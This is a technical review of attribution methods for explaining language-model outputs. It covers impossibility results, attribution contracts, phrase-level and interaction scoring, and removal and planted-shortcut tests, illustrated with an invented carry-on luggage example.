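The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method gives scores that sum to the difference between the output for the real input and the average output for a baseline. With a linear method, if the model's output is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. The marginal version of SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley-based methods, has both properties, and so does integrated gradients when the model is smooth enough.

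A model with one numerical input shows the difficulty. If the real input is 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0)$. Suppose three models all output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real input, but near the real input the first model's output is rising, the second's is flat and the third's is falling. All three get a score of 1, because the score depends only on the outputs at the baseline and the real input, however the model behaves between them.

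The general proof uses the same idea. It keeps the model's behaviour near the real input fixed and bends the function further away until the score takes any chosen value. Linearity makes it possible to do this for one feature at a time. For any two local behaviours that a user might want to tell apart, there are then two models that show those behaviours and have the same score. Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on any test that uses only the scores:

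$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when it is absent, both for the least favourable model. No test based on these scores can beat the trade-off of a coin toss, which achieves 50% on each.

The proof has two main conditions. The feature must vary continuously around its real value, with some of the baseline outside the small range of interest. The set of possible models must also include continuous piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent. The proof does not apply to linear models, because most attribution methods describe them correctly.

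SHAP and integrated gradients can satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, but the theorem shows that satisfying them doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Sarpong and Commey therefore aren't quite right to summarise it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

The first condition limits how the theorem applies to prompts. An embedding can vary continuously, but a word that is either present or absent has only two states. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to carry over to discrete inputs with more than a few values, which doesn't cover simple deletion. They also extend the theorem to groups of features, but the local behaviours in that extension are sums of separate one-feature effects, so it doesn't cover distinguishing a phrase from a set of synonyms. Cases A and B make a similar point for words by direct calculation.

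LIME and plain gradients fall outside the theorem because they aren't both complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but leave the proof to future work.

The theorem is also about the worst case, and training might rarely produce the awkward models it relies on. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They checked whether the scores could show which way to change a feature, or whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. None of the tests used text.

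Günther, Szabados and colleagues reach a related conclusion by a different argument in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025). They call an explanation informative if it narrows the set of possible models to a less complex one. By that standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. Their work concerns tabular data, so it applies only indirectly to language models. It suggests that an attribution score is more useful when we know something else about the model, such as that its output changes only gradually as its input changes.

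Bilodeau and colleagues' alternative is to run the model on many changed inputs. In one example with ten continuous features, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, assuming a known limit on how fast the output can change. Testing every combination of three words, each present or absent, takes only eight runs.

### Which case a real model is in

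All of these calculations start from a known set of outputs. They can show that three equal Shapley values fit both case A and case B, but finding out which case produced a particular map requires running the model.

Dhamdhere and colleagues put more trust in interaction scores. They say that a sentiment model should show an interaction between "not" and the word it negates, and that the network needs fixing if none is detectable. That is reasonable if the measurement is sound, but we have seen the sign of a score change when probabilities were converted to logarithms. A near-zero score can also be an average of positive and negative effects in different versions of the prompt. Both are worth checking before retraining the model.

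Real models probably fall between the two cases. "Luggage" might be enough for a vague reply about packing, while a reply about cabin limits needs "carry-on" as well. The same prompt could then resemble case B for one response token and case A for the next. Even all eight outputs for one token wouldn't show how the model produced them. The model might combine "carry-on" and "luggage" into a single internal representation early on, or keep them separate until just before it writes the token, and the eight outputs could be the same either way.

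## Experiments that change one choice in the explanation

Running a model on every version of a prompt becomes impractical as the prompt grows from three words to thirty. A check that takes less computation keeps the model and prompt fixed and changes one choice behind the explanation, such as which response token it covers or how the text is divided into units. If "suitcases" then falls in the ranking, its high score came partly from that choice. The comparison shows how far to trust a single attribution map, but not which ranking is correct.

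### Changing the question

In a preprint, Nguyen of Guide Labs lists five choices behind any set of attribution scores for generated text: the quantity being explained (such as a probability), what stays fixed, which part of the output is the target, how the model generates text, and which inputs may receive a score. Nguyen calls these choices together an attribution contract. Scores produced under different contracts can conflict without either set being wrong, because they measure different things.

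Nguyen's main experiments apply integrated gradients to answers of at most 16 tokens that OLMoE-1B-7B gave to questions from the Natural Questions dataset. They produced the earlier figures of 29% of the score for the generated prefix and 25% for the question. Another 10% went to the system prompt, the standing instructions before the question, and 36% went to formatting tokens. Much of that 36% went to the start-of-text marker, which has no content.

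Nguyen then repeated the calculation with the same prefix in both the model's input and the baseline. The prefix therefore didn't change along the integration path, and its score was exactly zero. This also changed the order of the prompt tokens. The old and new orders had a rank correlation of only 0.63, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| What changed | Rank correlation between prompt tokens | Overlap of the top five |
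|---|---|---|
| Prefix excluded from the scores | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Logit replaced by log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit replaced by probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability replaced by probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

An overlap of 0.56 means that, on average, fewer than three of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens kept their place in the top five.

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for mistaking the first kind of map for the second. Suppose a model invents a fact while summarising a document. In a map that includes the prefix, most of the score may fall on the summary so far, and a developer might conclude that the document had nothing to do with the error. The developer would then adjust how the model continues its own text, even though a misleading sentence in the document could have caused the error.

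When the prefix already contains "carry-on", the prompt has little effect on the probability of "luggage". As an invented example, suppose the prompt and the reply both mention "carry-on luggage". Deleting the phrase from the prompt cuts the probability of "carry" from 0.30 to 0.02 but only lowers that of "luggage" from 0.60 to 0.55. The natural log probability falls by 2.71 for "carry" and by 0.09 for "luggage".

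Excluding the prefix from the scores doesn't help here, because the prefix is still in the input and still makes "luggage" predictable. It may even make matters worse, because heat maps usually scale their colours to the largest score. Without the prefix's scores, a prompt word with a tiny effect could appear in the strongest colour.

Explaining the reply's phrase as one target does help. Log-probabilities of successive tokens add up, so the prompt's phrase scores about 2.80 for all of "carry-on luggage" (ignoring the hyphen and "on", which are nearly certain after "carry"). About 97% of that score comes from the first token. Nguyen describes this option as a span-level contract, though the correlations in the table are for single target tokens.

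### Logits, probabilities and topic words

The other rows of the table come from changing the quantity being explained. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Using logits, probabilities or log-probabilities does not change the ranking of possible next tokens, but it greatly changes the ranking of prompt words, for a reason directly relevant to related-word errors.

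Suppose the next word of a reply is almost certain to be "carry", "suitcases" or "bags", and all three start with equal logits. The prompt word "airport" adds 2 to each logit, while "cabin" adds 1 to the logit of "carry" alone. If we explain the logit of "carry", "airport" scores 2 and "cabin" scores 1. If we explain its log-probability, "airport" scores 0, because it raises all three logits equally, and "cabin" scores 0.55. A word that only sets the topic can therefore have the highest score in the logit map and a score of zero in the log-probability map of the same prediction. Both maps are calculated correctly, and they differ because they explain different quantities, not because of any phrase in the prompt.

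The difference between the probability and log-probability maps has another cause. At any one point, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability, so plain gradients would rank the prompt tokens identically for both. Integrated gradients adds up gradients at many points along a path. Points where the generated token is still unlikely get little weight in the probability map but can get a lot in the log-probability map.

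Some of the disagreement in these experiments may be numerical error, because the scores on this model often don't add up to the change in output. When Nguyen fixed the sub-networks to those used for the real input, the median gap between the two fell from 47% to 17%, so switching between sub-networks accounts for much of the gap. The rankings still weren't noise, since they beat random orders for 91% of the target tokens in a deletion test. But these results cover only one method and short factual answers, and a dialogue model might behave differently.

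A larger study with different methods found a similar amount of disagreement. Monteiro Paes and colleagues explained summaries from DistilBART, a small summarising model, using either the log-probability of the original summary or one of several measures of similarity between the original summary and the newly generated text. Rankings based on log-probability had correlations of 0.43 to 0.58 with rankings based on the similarity measures, which had correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 with one another. With another scoring algorithm and a question-answering model, the correlations with log-probability were 0.44 to 0.47. Because these methods delete text and don't use gradients, the switching problem in OLMoE can't fully explain the disagreement.

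### Why one word and not another

One way to remove the topic from an explanation is to ask why the model wrote one word and not some particular alternative. Yin and Neubig brought such contrastive questions to language models in 2022. Nguyen summarises their finding as attributions that differ from the ordinary ones and are easier to interpret, and other researchers have since used contrastive scores to study failures on benchmarks. The quantity under explanation is a difference:

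$$\log p(a) - \log p(b) = z_a - z_b$$

Here $a$ is the word the model generated, $b$ is the alternative, and $z$ is a logit. The term that converts logits into log-probabilities is the same for both words and cancels, so the difference between the words is the same on either scale.

In the airport example, asking "why 'carry' and not 'suitcases'?" gives "airport" a score of 0 and "cabin" a score of 1, which is probably what a person puzzled by the reply wants to know. But the scores depend on the alternative. If the question is "why 'carry' and not 'umbrella'?", and "airport" has no effect on "umbrella", then "airport" scores 2 and again ranks highest. A developer can get either map by choosing the alternative, so they should report which alternative they used.

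Contrastive scores are better suited to related-word errors than to incomplete phrases, because each prompt word still gets its own score and "carry-on" and "luggage" are still highlighted separately. The scores can also be near zero for every word in the prompt. That may be a useful result, since a model that hardly distinguishes cabin bags from suitcases would produce such scores.

### Influence that passes through the response

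Holding the prefix fixed leaves out the prompt's earlier effect on the prefix. If the prompt led the model to write "carry-on", and "carry-on" led it to write "luggage", then the prompt influenced "luggage" indirectly. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents CAGE, a method that tries to include such indirect influence.

CAGE starts from any ordinary attribution method. For every generated token, it takes the scores of all earlier tokens, in the prompt and the response alike, sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum. Each token then has a list of shares that add up to 1. If $A$ is the table of these shares, with a row for each token, the total influence along all routes is

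$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The first term contains direct influence, the second contains routes through one intermediate token, and so on. The sum is finite because each token can only influence later tokens.

Suppose the direct shares for the generated word "luggage" are 0.80 for the "carry-on" earlier in the reply, 0.05 for "carry-on" in the prompt and 0.15 for "suitcases" in the prompt. By direct influence, "suitcases" outranks the prompt's "carry-on" by three to one. Now suppose the reply's "carry-on" drew 0.70 of its score from the prompt's "carry-on" and 0.30 from "suitcases". The totals become 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.61 for the prompt's "carry-on" and 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.39 for "suitcases". Tracing the influence back one more step, with no other change, corrects the related-word error.

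But these totals are calculated by multiplying shares, and nobody has measured them by changing the prompt and letting the model write a new reply. Discarding negative scores also hides any word that made the output less likely. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence and don't claim that it matches the model's internal computation.

CAGE was tested on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models with five underlying attribution methods, scoring whole sentences to save computation. One dataset consisted of arithmetic word problems with added irrelevant sentences that read "Unrelated sentence." The measure was how many of the necessary sentences received between half and one and a half times the score that an equal split among them would give each one. CAGE did better than direct influence in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%.

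A useless map can get perfect coverage on that measure. If a problem has three necessary sentences and two irrelevant ones, a map that scores all five equally gives each 20%, which is within the acceptable range of about 17% to 50%. CAGE may tend to spread scores out because it adds indirect routes, and that alone could account for some of the 40%.

The removal tests are more convincing. When Walker and Ewetz deleted the highest-scored sentences first, CAGE's order lowered the probability of the original output faster in every comparison in the main results. The average gains were 11% on two datasets and 16% on the arithmetic problems. These experiments scored whole sentences, so they don't show whether CAGE would pick out "carry-on luggage" in a sentence that also mentions suitcases.

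### Changing the unit

If an explanation misses a phrase because the phrase's score is split among its words, one remedy is to give the whole phrase a single score. Tuan and colleagues tried this in two ways in an appendix to the dialogue study. In one trial, a parser divided the prompt and response into phrases, and LERG removed and scored whole phrases. In the other, LERG scored tokens as usual, and they then averaged the scores over each phrase.

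Merging words before the calculation and averaging their scores afterwards can give different results. In the earlier example where "suitcase" could replace "carry-on luggage", each word of the phrase had a Shapley value of 1/6. Merging the two words beforehand gave the phrase 1/2, the same as "suitcase", because the method then never tests one word of the phrase without the other. Averaging their scores afterwards would leave the phrase at 1/6, and adding them would bring it only to 1/3.

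Tuan and colleagues report that both trials gave trends similar to those for tokens, but they don't give the figures. They measured how well the model could still predict the human reply after they removed the top-scored parts of the prompt, or kept only those parts. A map can do well on that measure with "suitcases" at the top if the word helped the model predict the reply. The trials are therefore weak evidence on whether phrase units would have corrected the luggage map, and the appendix doesn't return to that dialogue. They kept tokens as their unit because they thought the basic unit of a dialogue was hard to define, and because one can always group tokens later.

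Monteiro Paes and colleagues use phrases for a more practical reason. Their method, MExGen, is for long documents, where scoring every word takes too many runs. It first scores whole sentences, then splits a few of the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words, leaves the others whole, and scores the mixed set again. It finds phrases by cutting a sentence along its grammatical structure until no piece exceeds a maximum length, then rejoining some of the short pieces.

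For an article of 20 sentences with 25 words each, deleting one word at a time takes 501 runs and deleting one sentence at a time takes 21, including the run on the intact text in each case. If we then split two of the sentences into five phrases each, there are 28 units to score (18 sentences and 10 phrases), which brings the total to 49 runs.

The coarse first step can also discard the text that matters. If two sentences both say that the passenger has only a cabin bag, deleting either one changes little. Both may then get low scores, and the method never scores the smaller parts within them. Boyle and colleagues similarly object that MExGen can miss important words within units that don't receive the top scores. Two of MExGen's three scoring algorithms remove several units at once, which could reveal the duplication, but they limit how many.

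Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, which divides a text into spans of tokens and gives every token in a span the same score. They removed the highest-scored units first, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how quickly the output changed. MExGen did better in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. When Llama-3-8B answered questions about short passages, MExGen scored between 55 and 57, depending on the algorithm, and PartitionSHAP scored 38.5. The exception was Flan-UL2 summarising news stories, where PartitionSHAP scored 33.2 and MExGen scored 32.1.

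The two methods in this comparison differ in their units, order of work and scoring, but two further results help separate these factors. Simple deletion within MExGen did almost as well as its more elaborate algorithms, so sophisticated scoring can't explain much of the lead. But when Monteiro Paes and colleagues gave an ordinary version of LIME the same units and number of runs as MExGen's own variant, it did clearly worse on one summarising task, so sensible phrase boundaries evidently don't guarantee a good ranking. They also reported, in an earlier version of the paper, that 88 machine-learning practitioners showed no significant preference between maps of whole sentences and maps that included smaller units.

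### Units that a person chooses

CafGa, a tool by Boyle and colleagues, lets the user select a stretch of text and make it a separate unit. The tool removes units in many combinations and asks the model for ten responses to each changed prompt. It then estimates a Shapley value for each unit from the proportion of responses to each prompt that pass a test the user sets, such as containing the word "no".

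In their worked example, GPT-4o mini had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer who loves steak but won't eat raw meat. The restaurant's only dish is steak tartare, which is raw, and the model correctly advised against it. Sentence-level scores highlighted the two sentences that mattered, but the user wanted to know whether the model had taken into account that tartare was the only dish. The user therefore scored "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish" as separate units. Both scored highly, the tool's fidelity measure rose from 0.77 to 0.96, and the user concluded that the model had reasoned correctly.

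The rise in fidelity is weaker evidence than it looks. The tool computes fidelity by removing the highest-scored units and plotting the change in the answer against the percentage of words removed. If four words in a twenty-word sentence matter, the tool has to remove all twenty when the units are sentences, but can remove just the four when the units are phrases. The curve improves because the units are smaller, and it would improve in the same way if the model had reacted to "tartare" and "only" without connecting them.

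The high scores don't establish the chain of reasoning either. They are consistent with a model that combined the three facts and with one that treated each as a separate reason for caution. Telling these apart would require removing the facts singly and together to see whether the answer depends on the combination. Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is somewhat circular, since it removes text to test an explanation that was itself made by removing text. They also say the measure becomes questionable when units are groups of words. Expert readers mostly preferred the hand-drawn units, but their preference is evidence about plausibility.

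### Scoring by meaning

*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) changes both the units that are scored and the question the explanation answers. Its method, ConceptX, scores only content words, leaving out words such as "the" and "on". It selects the content words with a parser and ConceptNet, a large public database of links between words and ideas. It then changes different combinations of these words, has the model answer again, and compares the meaning of each new response with a target by measuring the similarity of their embeddings.

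The target can be the original response, which gives a general explanation. It can also be a single idea such as "woman", and the scores then show which prompt words push the response towards that idea. A paraphrase of the original response counts as nearly unchanged, but a method based on the probability of the exact words might register a large effect.

ConceptX can delete a word, replace it with a neutral alternative that GPT-4o mini suggests, or replace it with an antonym from a dictionary. Replacement keeps the sentence grammatical, but it works better for some words than others. For example, "carry-on" has a rough opposite in "checked", but "luggage" has none.

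Each of ConceptX's concepts is a single word. Given "carry-on luggage", it would drop "on" and could score "carry" and "luggage" separately, so it doesn't recover the phrase. Scoring by meaning may also blur the distinction between carry-on luggage and suitcases, because an embedding will probably place replies about them close together. The prompt word responsible for whether the reply mentions one or the other would then get a low score.

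Amara and colleagues tested ConceptX on 1,000 short instructions with Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o mini. They kept only the top-scored words of each prompt, replaced the rest with dots, and checked how similar the new response was to the original. ConceptX matched or beat TokenSHAP, which scores every token. The test somewhat favours ConceptX because it measures similarity in much the same way as the scores do.

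The editing experiments with ConceptX are a more independent check. Changing the words ConceptX picked shifted the sentiment of the output by 0.252, against 0.131 for changing random words. In prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, changing the picked words cut the attacks' success rate from 46% to 24%. The method evidently finds words that matter to the response, and a user can change them one at a time.

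### When the unit supplies the phrase

A larger unit can also make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose a model responds to "luggage" and ignores "carry-on". If someone merges the two words before scoring them, the unit "carry-on luggage" gets the score that "luggage" would have had alone. The map highlights the right phrase, and the reader wrongly concludes that the model took "carry-on" into account. Scoring the words separately would have shown the fault, because "carry-on" would have scored zero.

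The same thing happens when a model uses both words but doesn't combine them. If each word adds 0.5 to the output regardless of the other, the merged unit scores 1.0, just as it would if the output depended on having both words together. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an example where the phrase "further skeletal remains" in a news story is highlighted as a source of the summary. The phrase clearly matters, because the summary closely follows its wording. But the three words form a block because of how the parser divided the sentence, and the map would show the same block if the model had relied on "remains" alone.

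Merging is still a reasonable way to find which passage the response came from, since a few extra words do no harm there. But it is a poor test of whether the model understood a phrase, because it assumes that the model did.

### Scoring combinations

The alternative is to keep small units and look for combinations that matter. The interaction index does this for pairs, but a prompt of 1,000 words has nearly half a million pairs and over 166 million triples. Kang and colleagues designed SPEX to search inputs of about that length without trying every combination. It writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each possible group of words:

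$$f(S) = \sum_{T} F(T) \prod_{i \in T} s_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of words left in the prompt, $s_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and −1 if it is masked, and $F(T)$ is the coefficient of the term for the group $T$. Three words give eight terms. If the output requires all three of "carry", "on" and "luggage", every coefficient is 1/8. If any one of "bags", "suitcases" and "luggage" is enough, the single-word coefficients are still 1/8, but the pair coefficients are −1/8. So the sign of the pair coefficients distinguishes a phrase from a set of substitutes, as the interaction index did.

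With 1,000 words, the number of possible terms is enormous, and SPEX assumes that only a few are large. It masks words in patterns designed so that a short calculation on the outputs groups the terms into a manageable number of sums. Most terms in each sum are close to zero, and some sums contain just one large term.

SPEX then identifies which words that term involves. If we flip "luggage" in every pattern, so that it is masked where it was present and present where it was masked, any term that includes "luggage" changes sign and the others stay the same. Flipping each word in turn would identify the group but take 1,000 rounds. SPEX instead flips chosen sets of words and uses the kind of code that corrects errors in transmitted data to identify the members from the pattern of sign changes. Once it has identified a term, it subtracts that term from the other sums. This leaves more sums with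 a single large term, and the process repeats.

SPEX still needs tens of thousands of model calls. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues reduced that about tenfold in *ProxySPEX* (2025), after observing that large groups of words rarely matter unless some smaller groups within them matter too. ProxySPEX masks words at random, records the model's outputs, and trains a boosted-tree model to predict them. The boosted-tree model sums the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which checks whether a few words are present, such as "luggage" and then, if it is present, "carry-on". Because each tree involves only a few words, ProxySPEX can compute the interaction terms exactly, without calling the language model again, and keep the largest ones.

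Trees suit ordinary phrases well. In the three-word case, each word has a term of its own, so splitting on "luggage" improves a tree's fit even before the tree splits on the rest of the phrase. Trees would be worse at fitting an output that depended on exactly one of two words being present, because neither word has any effect on average. That pattern is probably rare in prompts.

The reported gains for both methods are about 20% over scores for separate words, though for SPEX this is the best case. The gains are in $R^2$, the measure of fit, not in the share of phrases found. Adding the pair terms raises $R^2$ from 43% to 86% for both the three-word phrase and the three interchangeable words, so one still has to inspect the terms to tell these two kinds of combination apart. The masked copies are also missing many words, so part of the gain is in predicting how the model handles badly damaged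 text.

Interactions between single words can still be hard to read as phrases. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (NAACL 2025; also chapter 2 of Sun's thesis) compared explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans, using three techniques for each kind. One span technique links the tokens of two texts by how strongly they interact, then clusters closely linked tokens into spans. The groups therefore come from the model's behaviour, whereas MExGen takes them from a parser and CafGa from a user.

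Span pairs did best on most of the four properties that Sun and colleagues measured, although each kind of explanation had different strengths. One of the properties was agreement with human annotations, which favors phrases over fragments. All the models were classifiers that label a pair of texts, so the results don't cover generated responses. In a chatbot's reply, one span of each pair would be in text the model is still writing, and the first word of that span would already help predict the rest.

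## Tests of whether the highlighted words are the right ones

Researchers need to check a ranking against something other than another attribution map to find out whether it is right. In a removal test, they delete the highest-scored words, or keep only those, and measure how the model's output changes. This works on any prompt, including the luggage dialogue. A known-answer test works only on prompts or models that researchers have set up so that they already know which words matter.

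### Deleting the top words, or keeping only those

Tuan and colleagues ran both forms of removal test on LERG. In one, they deleted the top-scored share of the prompt and measured how much harder the human reply became to predict:

$$PPLC_R = \exp\Big\{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\big[\log p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}) - \log p(y_j \mid x_R, y_{<j})\big]\Big\}$$

Here $x_R$ is what remains of the prompt and $N$ is the number of tokens in the reply. The result is the reply's perplexity on the shortened prompt divided by its perplexity on the full one. A value of 1 means no change, and a higher value means that the deleted words mattered more. In the other test, they kept only the top-scored words, $x_A$, and measured the perplexity itself, where lower is better:

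$$PPL_A = \exp\Big\{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\log p(y_j \mid x_A, y_{<j})\Big\}$$

On the deletion test, LERG_S beat its Shapley counterpart by 12.8% and LERG_L beat LIME by 2.2%. On the keeping test, the margins were 5.1% and 3.4%. Every method that used perturbations used the same number. Tuan and colleagues also included random deletion as a baseline, because removing any words from the prompt makes the reply harder to predict. LERG_S also did better than the ordinary Shapley value on a second set of conversations and on news summaries.

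Part of LERG_S's lead may come from its use of log-probabilities, since its Shapley counterpart uses probabilities. Adding up a prompt word's LERG_S scores over the whole reply gives the word's average effect on the reply's log-probability, which is what both tests measure. Sharing a scale with the tests gives LERG_S an advantage on them, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would do on a different measure.

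The human reply had a lower perplexity when the model was given only the words LERG_S chose than when it was given the full prompt. Tuan and colleagues take this as a sign that the method finds the relevant words and avoids those that add uncertainty. The result is also a reason for caution, because a selection that makes the human reply more likely than the full prompt did does not reproduce the model's behaviour on that prompt.

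Nguyen's rule for such tests is to change only the words eligible for a score, hold everything else fixed, and re-score the original response instead of generating a new one. LERG's tests follow this rule. But with the prefix fixed, the prompt mainly affects the probability of a phrase's first token. Perplexity averages that effect over the whole reply, so missing a phrase affects the result less when the reply is longer. Suppose deleting "carry-on luggage" from the prompt cuts the probability of "carry" from 0.30 to 0.02 and changes nothing else. The perplexity of a 12-token reply rises by 25%, and that of a 40-token reply by only 7%.

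### How an incomplete phrase can pass

We can use the earlier invented model to check whether a removal test would catch the luggage error. In that model, "carry-on" added 0.2 to the output, "luggage" and "suitcase" added 0.6 each, and "carry-on" and "luggage" together added a further 0.6. Suppose these numbers are now changes in the reply's average log-probability per token, and that a map may highlight two words. Both columns below give the reply's perplexity as a multiple of its perplexity on the full prompt.

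| Highlighted words | After deleting them (higher is better) | Keeping only them (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "luggage" and "suitcase" | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| "carry-on" and "luggage" | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| "carry-on" and "suitcase" | 4.1 | 3.3 |

The deletion test ranks the wrong pair, "luggage" and "suitcase", above the phrase "carry-on luggage". Deleting "luggage" already removes the joint effect of the phrase, so deleting "carry-on" as well lowers the reply's score by only another 0.2, while deleting "suitcase" instead lowers it by another 0.6. These two drops would be the same if the joint effect were 5 instead of 0.6. The test rewards a map for highlighting one word of a phrase and then a word outside it, rather than the whole phrase.

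The keeping test gives the right result here because the joint effect remains only if both words are kept. It would fail if the joint effect were below 0.4. It also can't distinguish the maps when "suitcase" is a full substitute for the phrase, because keeping "luggage" and "suitcase" then predicts the reply as well as keeping "carry-on luggage" does. In that case, it is doubtful whether omitting the phrase from the map is an error, since the model doesn't need it.

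The results of LERG's keeping test are therefore more relevant to incomplete phrases than its other results, though a method can have the best average score and still regularly highlight only part of a phrase.

### Soft removal and its bias

Deleting words outright leaves unnatural text, so some researchers remove them at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. *ReAGent* (2024), by Zhixue Zhao and Boxuan Shan, applied two such measures to GPT-2, GPT-J and OPT models. Each token's score must lie between 0 and 1. For Soft-NS, short for normalised soft sufficiency, the score is the chance that the token's embedding stays in the input, and the embedding becomes zero otherwise. For Soft-NC, normalised soft comprehensiveness, the score is the chance that the embedding disappears. The measures are

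$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the Hellinger distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change. The distance is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. $\Delta_0$ is the distance when every embedding is zero. Higher scores are better on both measures.

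Huang and Chan found that a method can get better results on these measures by giving high scores everywhere, because it then keeps more words under Soft-NS and removes more under Soft-NC. Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another scores them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A heat map scaled to its largest score would look the same for both, but Soft-NS would keep an average of 1.8 words for the first method and 0.6 for the second.

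The effect was large on film reviews with a Llama model. Random scores kept 80 words on average, Huang and Chan's Grad-ELLM kept 62, and integrated gradients kept 18. The original Soft-NS ranked random scores second of eight at 0.132, just behind Grad-ELLM at 0.138 and well ahead of integrated gradients at 0.089, so it is of little use for choosing between methods.

Their correction fixes the expected share of retained words, $\pi$, and makes every method meet it. They raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals $\pi$:

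$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $m$ is the number of tokens. They repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

This equalises the number of retained words, but not the contrast between them. With $\pi$ at 0.5, the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 become 0.86, 0.47 and 0.17, while 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.61, 0.51 and 0.38. The original scores had the same proportions in both sets, but the corrected test treats the sets differently unless one first puts them on a common scale.

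Huang and Chan compared eight methods and random scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, averaging over five datasets:

| Corrected measure | Model | Highest result | Grad-ELLM | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-NS | Llama | 0.505 (DeepLIFT) | 0.487 | 0.427 |
| Soft-NS | Mistral | 0.467 (Input×Gradient, saliency) | 0.454 | 0.365 |
| Soft-NC | Llama | 0.919 (Grad-ELLM) | 0.919 | 0.779 |
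| Soft-NC | Mistral | 0.520 (Grad-ELLM) | 0.520 | 0.499 |

DeepLIFT, Input×Gradient and saliency are all gradient-based methods. No method led on both measures. Grad-ELLM's lead on Llama also depends on one dataset of yes-or-no questions, BoolQ, where Soft-NC values are several times larger than on the others. On the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, behind plain attention weights and the Value Zeroing method, which both average 0.57.

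The comparison with random scores is more worrying than the small differences between the best methods. Huang and Chan found that most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about half. They can't say whether the model needs that much context to do the task at all or whether the methods rank their top words in the wrong order. Readers of a heat map usually look at a handful of words, so the range where these methods do poorly is the one that matters most to them.

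ReAGent's own attribution method did much better than integrated gradients on the original measures for the smallest GPT-2 model and a long-range prediction task. On the corrected Soft-NC, Huang and Chan found that it did slightly worse than random scores on Llama and as well as them on Mistral. But they capped its search at 32 steps to save computation, whereas the original experiments allowed up to 5,000, so their result isn't a fair test of the method.

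The soft measures treat phrases much as the hard tests do. Suppose "luggage" scores 0.9 and "carry-on" scores 0.3. Under Soft-NS, both words are kept 27% of the time, and raising "carry-on" to 0.9 would increase that to 81%. Under Soft-NC, at least one of the words is removed 93% of the time, and the same change would increase that only to 99%. A method's Soft-NC score therefore rises little when it highlights the rest of a phrase. Grad-ELLM's best results are on Soft-NC, so they add little to the evidence from "very little positive" that it finds whole phrases.

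### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts in the training data so that they knew which words an explanation should highlight. They were motivated by other researchers' finding that sentiment classifiers largely ignored the rest of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" alone doesn't make a review negative, so an explanation has to highlight more than one token to show what the classifier learned.

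Researchers added invented tokens to copies of real texts and made the label depend on those tokens. In the simplest version, one token determined the label. In another, that token determined the label only if a second token was also present. In the last, two tokens appeared together and their order determined the label. To ensure that neither token of a pair was enough alone, the researchers also put single tokens into ordinary texts and left the labels unchanged.

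They then trained two older kinds of network, BERT and an LSTM, on the mixed data. These classifiers labelled new texts containing the planted tokens with at least 99.7% accuracy, while classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50%, the level of chance. The classifiers trained on the mixed data must therefore have used the planted tokens.

The main measure was precision, the share of the planted tokens that appear at the top of the ranking, counting as many places as there are planted tokens. The results for short film reviews were as follows:

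| Classifier and method | One token | Token with a partner | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LSTM, size of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| BERT, size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT, LIME with 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| BERT, integrated gradients with a mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Several methods that found a single token almost every time did much worse with two. On longer reviews, the precision of gradient times input fell from 1.00 with one token to 0.35 with two. A method that made an incomplete-phrase error every time, finding one token of the pair and missing the other, would have a precision of 0.50.

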